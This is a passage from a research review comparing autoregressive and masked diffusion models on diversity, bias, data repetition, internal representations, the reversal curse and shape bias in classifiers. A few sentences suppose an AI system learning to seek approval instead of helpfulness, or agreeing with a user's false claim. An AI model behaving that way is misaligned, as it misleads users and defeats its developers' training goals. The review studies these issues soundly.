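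Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained an autoregressive model and a masked diffusion model on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, for the same number of steps on the same hardware. Each model then wrote 1,000 stories. The autoregressive model began 99.8% of its stories with the word "Once", and only 3.3% of them had a five-word opening that no other story shared, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories. The diffusion stories were less fluent, with occasional grammatical errors, and some seemed to start in the middle of a scene.

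The difference was almost entirely in the openings. Across whole stories, the share of distinct word pairs was 0.275 for the autoregressive model and 0.297 for the diffusion model, and the two scored nearly the same on a standard measure of how much each model's stories resembled one another.

Vicentino's explanation is that an autoregressive model commits to the most probable opening and then has to continue from it, while a diffusion model can write the middle first. This explanation must be incomplete, because two perfect learners would begin with "Once upon a time" equally often if both wrote one token at a time.

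The samplers are an obvious possible cause. For the autoregressive model, Vicentino used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words likelier, and kept only the most likely words that together account for 90% of the probability. Suppose the model gives "Once" a probability of 80% and 20 other words 1% each. The temperature setting raises "Once" to about 92%, and the cut-off then removes every other word, so the sampler always picks "Once" even though the model gave it only 80%. The diffusion sampler started at a temperature of 1.2, which makes likely words less likely, and also penalised repetition.

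The diffusion model also had 31.6% more parameters, and Vicentino used only one random seed. The paper doesn't report how many of the training stories begin with "Once", so it's unclear which model was closer to the data. The paper does measure a behavioural tendency over many samples, but only for one kind of text, and it doesn't separate the effect of each model from that of its sampler. An easy follow-up would be to make the diffusion model write from left to right with the autoregressive model's temperature and cut-off.

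In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, using BERT-style masked language models instead of diffusion models. They trained pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair differed only in their loss and attention pattern.

Most of their tests measured ability, but one measured a disposition. They gave the models sentences about people in various occupations and recorded which pronoun each model preferred. Both the autoregressive and the masked models favoured male pronouns, the autoregressive ones perhaps slightly more. The masked models chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often.

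They had to measure the preference in two ways. A masked model filled in a blank where the pronoun belonged, whereas an autoregressive model scored the complete sentence with each pronoun in turn. In principle this shouldn't matter, because the probability of a pronoun given the rest of the sentence is

$$p(\text{she} \mid \text{rest}) = \frac{p(\text{sentence with } \textit{she})}{\sum_w p(\text{sentence with } w)}$$

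where $w$ runs over the possible pronouns. Two perfect learners would therefore prefer the same pronoun under either method. The difference must come from imperfect learning, and 2 trillion tokens weren't enough to remove it.

This is probably the best evidence so far that changing the objective, along with its attention pattern, can change a socially relevant tendency while the data stay the same, but it covers only one tendency on one benchmark. The masked models were also trained with 15% to 30% of the text hidden, so they were rarely trained on text with only one blank, which may have affected their choices.

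### When the data repeat

Holding the data fixed also means holding fixed how often the models see it, because repetition can reverse which objective looks better.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on small sets of text, repeating the text up to 800 times. With 100 million unique tokens and the amount of training usually recommended for a single pass, the autoregressive model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65. The best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the diffusion model's final lead may be larger. More passes made the autoregressive models worse, while the diffusion models were still improving.

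Diffusion models need a lot of compute to outperform autoregressive models. The team estimates that the compute required grows with the number of unique tokens to the power of 2.174, so doubling the unique tokens multiplies it by about 4.5.

Repetition hurts diffusion models less because they get a new pattern of blanks each time they see a text. To test this explanation, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained autoregressive models on several token orders. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 passes came close to that of diffusion. These models were still autoregressive, so the improvement didn't depend on full attention.

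In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal with larger models. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters learned about as much from 500 million unique tokens as an autoregressive one learned from 1.5 billion. They also trained two 1.7-billion-parameter coding models, one of each type, on 10 billion unique tokens repeated about 150 times, and the diffusion model again overtook the autoregressive one. Diffusion models did eventually overfit when the dataset was small enough and the model large enough.

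The two teams disagree about whether noise helps autoregressive models. Prabhudesai and colleagues hid some of the input tokens during next-token training and saw no improvement in loss. Ni and colleagues did much the same and saw better benchmark scores, with the best results when 10% of the tokens were hidden. The different measures could explain the disagreement. Ni and colleagues found that an autoregressive model can keep improving on multiple-choice questions while its loss on new text gets worse. They suggest that repetition makes the model overconfident about some passages, which raises the loss sharply without changing which answer it ranks first.

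If that's right, heavy repetition could damage an autoregressive model's calibration before it damages its accuracy. Calibration is the closest thing to a disposition that either study bears on, and neither measured it directly.

Samuel and Charpentier's work on mixing the two losses has the advantage of using one architecture for everything. They always had the network use its state at one position to predict the token at the next, and changed only the attention pattern and whether the input contained blanks. Their models had 470 million parameters and trained on 32 billion tokens, including repeats. On nine tests of language and knowledge, with zero for guessing and 100 for a perfect score, the results were:

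| Times each text appeared | Next-token loss only | Best mixture of both losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | 26.9 |
| 32 | 22.0 | 23.9 |
| 128 | 9.4 | 19.1 |

For heavily repeated data, Samuel and Charpentier recommend a mixture that applies the next-token loss to each text about 16 times and uses masked diffusion the rest of the time. Again, they measured only loss and ability.

These results make dispositions harder to compare, because one model may be much more capable than the other after identical training. A less capable model may agree with a user's false claim simply because it hasn't learned the relevant facts. Researchers would have to compare the models at equal ability as well as after equal training.

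### A shared bias in public models

A group at Cambridge and Qualcomm used public models to test whether diffusion training removes autoregressive models' well-known tendency to rely too heavily on nearby text. That tendency could matter for safety if a developer's instructions are at the start of a long conversation.

*In-Context Learning in Diffusion Language Models*, by Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, compares the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream with the autoregressive models Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, respectively. In one test, the models were given a series of labelled film reviews, with the labels reversed after 50 examples. LLaDA switched to the new labels as quickly as the autoregressive models did. In another, a question was placed between two groups of examples that used different labels, such as Yes/No on the left and A/B on the right. The base versions of both diffusion models usually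 answered with the labels on the left, even though they could see both sides.

Overall, the diffusion models had the same biases as the autoregressive ones, but more weakly. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the main cause may be the training data. This is plausible because in ordinary writing the words nearest a missing word are usually the most useful for predicting it, and any model that learns to predict text well should learn this pattern. LLaDA is the important case because it was never trained on next-token prediction.

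A fuller study, *Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues, 2025), used prompts with 50 worked examples, only ten of them relevant to the question. Both diffusion models did best when the relevant examples were next to the question, wherever the question appeared in the prompt. Autoregressive models often also do well when the relevant information is at the very beginning, which researchers mainly attribute to causal attention. The diffusion models' accuracy showed no strong effect of this kind.

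This time the team proposed that the loss itself contributes to the bias. The $1/t$ weighting in the masked diffusion loss puts more emphasis on lightly masked texts, where nearby words are usually enough to predict the hidden tokens. Texts with less than half of their tokens hidden supply half of the total weight, compared with a quarter if the loss counted every hidden token equally. Heavily masked texts therefore still supply half of the training signal. Nobody has tested the explanation by training otherwise identical models with different loss weightings.

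There is some evidence that changing the loss can change the bias towards nearby examples. Piskorz and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA with an extra loss term that penalised it for changing its answer when they added more blanks after the prompt. This also reduced the base model's preference for nearby examples. The bias may well come from the data even if changing the loss can reduce it. The group acknowledges that it can't fully separate these causes, because the developers of LLaDA and Dream haven't released important details of their training, including the exact datasets.

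### What a converted model inherits

Dream's results show why its starting weights matter. It did better when relevant examples were to the left of the question, much like the autoregressive model it came from. It was also less sensitive than LLaDA to extra blanks. When Piskorz and colleagues added blanks after the prompt and scored only the first one, accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points for LLaDA's base version and 27 for its assistant version. Dream's corresponding drops were about six and eight points. The researchers suspect that Dream relies less on the blanks because it did most of its learning without them.

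Weller and colleagues tested inheritance more directly by training their finished models on the opposite objective for up to 50 billion tokens. Autoregressive models converted to masking stayed close to their original scores on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On a search task they improved a lot. At 400 million parameters, the converted model scored 41.4 and a model trained with masking throughout scored 42.2. Conversion can therefore remove most of one difference between two models and leave another almost unchanged.

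The length of the original training matters too. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) found that next-token prediction followed by masking worked better than masking alone. Weller and colleagues found the reverse. They point out that the earlier study used only 100 billion tokens, and that next-token prediction has an advantage in short training runs.

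Studies comparing Dream with Qwen2.5, including those on internal layers and hallucination rates, would benefit from another control in which researchers continue training Qwen2.5 with next-token prediction on the text used to convert it into Dream. Comparing Dream with that model would hold the extra text constant. Researchers could also test Dream at several points during a longer conversion to see whether an inherited tendency fades. This kind of control matters even more for DiffusionGemma, because its parent was already a finished assistant.

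## Internal representations in language models

Behavioural tests cover only the prompts that researchers think to try. If two training objectives led networks to encode text differently, that could point to differences in behaviour that tests have missed. Safety tools that read a model's activations, such as lie detectors, might then fail on a diffusion model if they were built for an autoregressive one.

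### How researchers compare activations

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and each layer adds an update to that vector. Cosine similarity measures how much the update changed the vector's direction. If $u$ is the vector before the layer and $v$ is the vector after it,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the vector's direction didn't change. The measure ignores changes in length. It can also stay close to 1 despite a small but important change if the vectors have a large component in common. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but the sign of the second number could encode whether a statement is true.

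Cosine similarity doesn't work between vectors from separately trained networks, because the seventh number in one network's vectors has no particular connection to the seventh number in the other's. Researchers instead give both networks the same inputs and compare how each network arranges them. One measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Researchers list the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input in each network, then average the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. This measure ignores how far away the neighbours are.

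Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two networks' vectors, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted, then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when one network's arrangement is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's. It can fall when some distances stretch more than others, even if every input keeps the same neighbours.

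Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text or the answer from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it.

### Redundant layers in LLaDA

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli et al., 2026) compares LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, with the autoregressive Qwen2.5 and with Dream, a diffusion model initialized from Qwen2.5's weights. In LLaDA, layers 1 to 13 barely changed the direction of the representation vectors, with similarities above 0.95. Most of the change came later, especially in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5 had no such stretch of nearly unchanged layers, and Dream's profile closely followed Qwen2.5's.

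The vectors of adjacent tokens were also very similar in the first half of LLaDA's layers, but differed substantially at every depth in Qwen and Dream. The team calls this token-by-token change a recency bias, but it is different from the preference for nearby examples that Piskorz and colleagues measured in the models' answers.

If a layer hardly changes the vectors, the network may be able to do without it. The team ranked each model's layers by similarity and skipped the highest-ranked ones, never two in a row. This is how many problems the models then solved on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths:

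| Layers skipped | LLaDA, assistant | Dream, base | Dream, assistant | Qwen2.5, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 74% | 80% | 62% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 73% | 51% |
| 4 | 74% | 50% | 14% | 26% |
| 6 | 74% | 16% | 3% | 4% |

LLaDA kept 94% of its original score when six of its 32 layers were skipped, while Qwen kept only 42% when four of its 28 were skipped. Across four maths and coding tests, LLaDA kept an average of 92% with six layers skipped. Its early layers still contribute, though, and a layer seems dispensable mainly when its neighbours are in place. With eight layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K score when the skipped layers were spread out, but only 40% when some were allowed to be adjacent.

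Goel and colleagues attribute the redundancy to the diffusion objective, but their comparison can't establish this. Diffusion training with full attention isn't enough to produce a plateau in a network that starts from autoregressive weights, since Dream was trained this way and has none. LLaDA differs from Qwen in its data and tokenizer as well as its objective, and with only one model of each kind, we can't tell which difference matters. They acknowledge that LLaDA was the only diffusion model they could find that was of comparable size and trained from scratch.

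The skipping results also depend on post-training. With four layers skipped, Dream's base version solved 50% of the problems and its assistant version 14%. That gap is larger than the one between the Dream and Qwen assistants, and it can't come from a difference in pretraining objective. Qwen's starting score of 62% is also suspicious, because Dream began with Qwen's weights and scored 80%. The prompts or the scoring may not have suited Qwen.

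Diffusion could still be the cause. Researchers could test this with little effort by measuring layer similarity in public models trained on the same data under different objectives.

### Masked and causal training on the same data

Weller and colleagues trained pairs of masked and autoregressive models that differ only in loss and attention, which makes them useful for comparing representations. They tested the representations indirectly, by measuring how well the models performed on different tasks. Masked models were much better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. One with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, while an autoregressive model with 400 million scored 88.2. Autoregressive models were better on tests that mostly involve continuing a text, averaging 59.0 against 50.7 at 1 billion parameters. Part of that gap may come from how the masked models had to generate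 text. They repeatedly filled the first of three blanks at the end of the text, which masked models rarely have to do in training.

Converting a masked model to next-token prediction didn't close the gap with a model that had used next-token prediction throughout. At 1 billion parameters, the converted model averaged 52.2. It solved 18.9% of GSM8K problems, while the other model solved 32.0%. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, however, the converted model scored 37.0% and the other model scored 27.0%, which is close to guessing.

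The pronoun test, in which masked models chose gender-neutral pronouns more often, used sentences from the WinoGender benchmark, with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female cases. Larger models of both kinds chose female pronouns more often, although the trend was less regular for the masked ones. These results describe the models' outputs, and two models could encode the same association between nurses and women but differ in how strongly it affects the pronoun they choose. A probe on the word "nurse" would help show whether the association itself differs between models.

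*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* controls for attention during fine-tuning by using full attention for all 38 models at that stage, whatever they had used in pretraining. Masked pretraining still gave better results on classifying texts and answering questions about them. Causal pretraining, which means next-token prediction with causal attention, was as good or better at labelling individual words. Causally pretrained models were also less sensitive to the choice of learning rate in fine-tuning.

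Starting with causal training, even for only a quarter of training, may have worked better than masking alone simply because models learn faster at first from next-token prediction. But Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) found in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* that causal training can also have a lasting effect on a network already trained with masking.

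Researchers took a French language model already trained with masking and trained it further on 10 billion tokens of biomedical text, using masking for one version and next-token prediction for the other. They then trained both versions with masking on another billion tokens. The version trained with next-token prediction averaged 61.6 on eight medical tasks, compared with 58.9 for the other. In English, where the starting model had probably seen more medical text, the gain was less than one point.

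The researchers measured the divergence between the models' internal representations, defined as one minus CKA. Across all layers, the detour model diverged from the masked one by about 56.5%, not much more than the 49.7% between two masked models that differed only in their random seeds. The effect of the detour was concentrated in the first eight layers, where the divergence was more than nine times what a change of seed produced. It stayed almost constant over 8 billion more tokens of masking.

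Freezing experiments tied these layers to the better scores. The benefit disappeared when the researchers froze the first eight layers during the detour, but remained when they froze seven middle layers instead. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of LLaDA with Qwen, because the data, starting weights and amount of training were the same. It can't separate the effects of the loss and the attention pattern, because both changed together. But it shows that a network's representations can depend on the order of its training objectives, and that a later objective doesn't necessarily erase the effects of an earlier one.

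### Carrying representations over to diffusion

Dream kept Qwen's layer profile even though its training wasn't designed to preserve it. In *Don't Retrain—Align*, Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to preserve the original representations. They made two copies of the autoregressive model Qwen3, froze one, and trained the other to fill in blanks using full attention. An extra loss term penalised the trained copy when its vectors pointed in a different direction from the frozen copy's, at every layer and token.

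The extra term raised scores on a coding test where a model passes if any of ten attempts works. The score of a 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 24.9 to 31.0 after 200,000 training steps, and that of a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 31.1 to 40.5. The converted model also reached a given score up to four times faster. The team suggests that linguistic representations are universal regardless of generation order, so conversion only has to teach the model a new way to decode.

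The experiment supports the narrower claim that representations learned by next-token prediction are good enough for diffusion. It doesn't show that a diffusion model trained from scratch would learn the same ones, and LLaDA's unusual layer profile is a reason to doubt that it would. The frozen copy also received the complete text, while the copy being trained received a text with blanks, so the penalty gave the latter extra information about the words it had to recover. That information may explain some of the improvement.

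### The reversal curse

A model can learn from its training data that the capital of France is Paris and still be unable to say which country has Paris as its capital. This failure is called the reversal curse. It mostly affects facts stored in the weights, and strong models can often infer the reverse when the fact is in the prompt.

A simple explanation for the reversal curse is that next-token prediction trains a model in only one direction. On the sentence "Ann's parent is Bob", the model is trained to predict *Bob* from *Ann*, but never *Ann* from *Bob*. A masked diffusion model is trained to do both, because training sometimes hides *Ann* and leaves *Bob* visible. Diffusion models might therefore avoid the reversal curse.

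*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete. Training on "▢ is Knowledge" teaches a model to recover *Power* from a word to the right of the blank. The reversed question, "Knowledge is ▢", puts that word on the left. The loss does not require what the model learned in one arrangement to carry over to the other.

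Their answer lies in how the network handles position. In a model with a single attention layer, the support that a visible word B gives to the answer A is a product,

$$\alpha \times Y_{A,B}$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ is the learned association between the two words and $\alpha$ is how much attention the blank pays to B. With relative position encodings, which most current language models use, the position of B affects only the attention. The association itself is the same on either side of the blank, so strengthening it in one order also helps in the other.

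The team tested this on short sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital. The models then had to recover the lowercase letter from a capital on its left. An autoregressive model scored 0% at every length tested, while the diffusion model scored between 34% and 56%. With the diffusion objective unchanged and sequences of ten tokens, the position encoding alone made an enormous difference:

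| Position encoding | Accuracy in the trained order | Accuracy in the reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE (relative, used in LLaDA and Dream) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi (relative) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Part of diffusion's apparent advantage may therefore come from its usual architecture. The autoregressive model followed the design of GPT-2, which used absolute positions. If it kept that feature, the fairest comparison is between 0% and 11.5%. Jeon and colleagues also trained LLaDA on parent-child facts in only one order. The probability of the right answer to reversed questions rose steadily but stayed below the probability in the trained order.

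A separate experiment on LLaDA was less encouraging. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained its base model on 1,513 facts of the form "Ann's parent is Bob" and then on question-and-answer pairs such as "Ann's parent is whom?" They tested it on the same facts with four questions:

| Question | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Ann's parent? | Bob | 92.0% |
| Whose child is Ann? | Bob | 24.5% |
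| Who is Bob's child? | Ann | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is Bob? | Ann | 24.9% |

The paper presents this as evidence that diffusion models still suffer from the reversal curse, but much of the failure must come from the change of wording. The model did worse on "Whose child is Ann?" than on either reversed question, even though "Whose child is Ann?" goes from Ann to Bob, the same order as in training.

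The question-and-answer stage probably also adds to the asymmetry. It always showed the question and hid the answer, so it trained only one direction. When this stage used "Bob's child is whom?" instead, the pattern flipped. The model scored 94.8% on Bob's child and 47.9% on Ann's parent, even though the original facts were all about Ann's parent. He and colleagues tried to fix the problem by hiding whole names at once and adding some reversed facts and exercises on how the two relations correspond, but accuracy on "Who is Bob's child?" rose by only about three points, to 49.8%.

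The training loss can leave the answer to a reversed question undetermined, just as it can with the continuation of "York" in the two-city world. The architecture and later training help determine the answer. The reversal curse also complicates safety testing, because a model that fails one version of a question may still have the answer stored.

### Do capable models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable networks become more alike, whatever their objective, data or type of input, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and found that the ten nearest neighbours of each item overlapped more when the language model was better at predicting text.

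*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity between models' representations rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Larger models use vectors with more dimensions, which raises centered kernel alignment (CKA) by chance when there are only about a thousand inputs. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs, any of which could score high by chance.

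To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recorded the scores that resulted. If $c$ is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\, 0\right)$$

After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The team concluded that the models' representations converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

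Other work has questioned the neighbour result. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the trend with model ability weakens on larger collections of images and captions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the original link between performance and similarity held only for neighbour overlap. By contrast, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds agreement on relations between inputs at both small and large scales, but much weaker agreement on distances.

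In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to several of these studies, arguing that the correction for CKA can remove a real trend because the best match among shuffled scores tends to be higher for larger models. If the raw score rises from 0.50 to 0.55 as models grow, while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the corrected score falls from 0.38 to 0.31. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When the team compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction.

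Shi and colleagues also explain part of the decline in overlap on larger collections. The ten nearest neighbours among a million images are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand, so the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. In several of their tests, overlap stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question, which seems right, because their reply weakens the main argument against convergence but doesn't provide strong evidence for it.

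The debate provides little evidence about how training objectives affect representations in language models. Gröger and colleagues studied vision models trained by several methods, including classification, filling in missing parts of images and matching images with captions, but their language models all came from three autoregressive families. We therefore can't infer from the agreement between these language models and the vision models whether a masked diffusion model would develop the same representations.

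### Similar representations and similar behaviour

Even models with strongly convergent representations could behave differently, because behaviour also depends on how later layers use the information. For example, two models might both encode that a user's claim is false, but one might correct the user while the other agrees.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) looked for this kind of gap in 16 autoregressive models, using 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness. It split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. In the middle layers, pairs of models that gave different answers had more similar representations (0.951) than pairs that gave the same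 answer (0.906).

The high scores should be read with some caution because CKA can be high without any shared learning. Networks with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The low similarity in later layers is still informative, since it means that a shared objective, next-token prediction, was not enough to make the models' later processing alike.

Usama and Chang also tested whether the models used the information they shared. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another would answer correctly 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the activations that the probe relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. The models may have had other copies of the same information, but the result shows why a successful probe is weak evidence of what causes a behaviour.

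Similar representations would still be useful. A probe that detects false statements in one model, or a direction that developers add to the activations to steer behaviour, might work in another model after a simple transformation. This seems most promising for models converted with the method of Peng and colleagues, which keeps the vectors at every layer close to those of the original model. Developers would still have to test the converted model's behaviour directly, because it could represent a false statement exactly as the original model does but respond to it differently.

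## Which features image and text classifiers rely on

Two models can encode the same information and still base their decisions on different parts of it. Suppose nearly every cow in a collection of photos is standing on grass. One classifier might learn to recognise cows by their outlines and another by the grass, and both would do well on new photos from the same collection. Their answers would differ only on unusual photos, such as one of a cow on a beach. The classifier that relies on grass has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but isn't what the developers meant the model to use.

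Reliance on a cue is a disposition because it describes how a model would respond across cases where cues disagree. It also resembles a central worry in alignment, that a system trained to be helpful might learn to seek approval instead, because helpful answers usually win approval during training. Developers could detect the difference only by testing cases where being helpful and winning approval require different answers. Classifiers don't pursue goals, so studying them can't establish whether this will happen, but researchers can use them to separate an intended cue from one that usually accompanies it and see which the model follows.

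*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models recognise shape, using pairs of images made from the same 16 square patches. In one pair, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it recognises both images, which it can't do from texture alone. One model trained on human labels scored 76% on ImageNet, a standard photo-recognition test, but 24% on these pairs. SigLIP, a similar network trained to match images with captions, scored 75% on ImageNet and 78% on the pairs.

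### How a generative model classifies

Much of the evidence comes from comparing two kinds of classifier. A discriminative classifier takes an input $x$ and outputs a probability for each label $y$. A generative classifier works in the opposite direction and computes, for each label, how probable the input would be if that label were correct. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(x)}$$

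The denominator is the same for every label, so if the labels are equally common, the best choice is the label that makes the input most probable.

An autoregressive model can classify text by placing a label token at the start of a passage and comparing how probable the words are after each label. Suppose the log-probabilities of the words in a film review add up to −40.2 after "positive" and −41.6 after "negative". The review is then about four times ($e^{1.4}$) as probable after "positive", so if the two labels were equally likely beforehand, "positive" has a probability of 80%.

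Diffusion models don't provide this probability directly. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, estimated it from how well a model removes noise:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Have the model reconstruct the image with the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", then do the same for every other category.
3. Measure the squared distance between each reconstruction and the original.
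4. Repeat with fresh noise, and choose the category with the lowest weighted average error.

### Shape and texture

Jaini and colleagues applied this method to pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. Robert Geirhos and others had introduced these pictures in 2018. A model's shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

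where $N_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ those that match the texture. Other answers don't count.

| Classifier | Training | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Diffusion, with captions | 99% |
| People | | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion | Diffusion, with captions | 93% |
| Parti | Autoregressive, with captions | 92% |
| ViT-22B | Labelled images | 87% |
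| CLIP, one prompt | Contrastive, with captions | 80% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | Contrastive, with captions | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 21% |

The three image generators were the first models to show a human-like shape bias. When researchers used 80 wordings of each label instead of one, with the same CLIP weights, CLIP's shape bias fell by 23 points and its accuracy on distorted images rose from 55% to 71%. Some of the gap in shape bias between CLIP and the generators may therefore come from how researchers turn each model into a classifier.

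### Rival explanations for the shape bias

Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion models' shape bias comes from the noise used in training, which hides fine texture more readily than outlines. When they trained ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, or to 78% when the test images were noisy too. Noise can therefore raise shape bias without any generative training. But diffusion can't be the whole explanation, because Parti, an autoregressive model trained to predict images piece by piece rather than remove noise, still scored 92%.

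Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, point to a simpler cause of Imagen's shape bias. Imagen receives each picture at only 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. Shrinking the pictures in the same way for OpenCLIP, an open contrastive model, raised its shape bias from 60% to 91%, and blurring them raised it to 96%, the human average. OpenCLIP's weights stayed the same, so a shape bias can come from how software prepares the input, much as other tendencies can come from the sampler.

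This explanation fits Imagen better than the other two generators. Parti received images at 256 × 256 pixels and Stable Diffusion at 512 × 512, both larger than the 224 × 224 that Wolff and colleagues give as the full resolution. However, both models compress images before processing them, which may also remove some texture.

The training data could also matter. All three generators learned from captioned images, whereas ResNet-50 learned from about 1.3 million labelled photos. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance made image classifiers rely markedly more on shape. CapPa, which generates captions but not images, had a higher shape bias than most discriminative models but a lower one than the three generators. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from changing the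 images used to train a network.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) held most of these factors fixed. The team trained 11 versions of one network on the same images, varying the mix of a discriminative objective (choosing the right label) and a generative one (assigning high probability to real images). Shape bias rose to about 70% as the generative share increased, though the team couldn't reliably score the purely generative version because it had never learned the categories. The networks saw no captions, so the generative objective seems to raise shape bias by itself. The team's explanation is that a patch of texture is often enough to pick a label, whereas a probable image has to be coherent as a whole.

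Their results also show that comparisons can mislead when the models' architectures differ. An earlier study had found that a generative model was better than a supervised one at predicting people's judgements of how glossy a surface looks. With the architecture held fixed, the purely discriminative network outperformed the purely generative one, and an even mixture of the two did best.

### Problems with measuring shape bias

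Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a model recognises shapes or textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

Measured shape bias also depends on which labels a model can choose from. When standard convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, a shape bias of 16%. With a restricted list, they named the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30%, a shape bias of 40%.

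The 96% figure for humans may also be inflated, because people agreed much less about the textures than about the shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the texture cues include colour and pieces of outline, so a model that follows them isn't necessarily relying on texture.

Because shape bias is a ratio, a model can raise it simply by getting worse at texture. The wolf-and-elephant test doesn't use this ratio. Doshi and colleagues found that several training methods known to raise shape bias, including training on images with altered textures, barely changed performance on the test. The best performers among 86 models included DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. None of these generates images, so a model doesn't need a generative objective to make good use of shape.

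### Spurious correlations

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested more realistic shortcuts. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. The researchers trained every model from scratch, using diffusion for images and next-token prediction for text. The hard tests below measure accuracy on the worst-scoring group, on data from a new setting, or both:

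| Task | Ordinary test, discriminative | Ordinary test, generative | Hard test, discriminative | Hard test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type (Waterbirds) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Cell images from a new hospital (Camelyon) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

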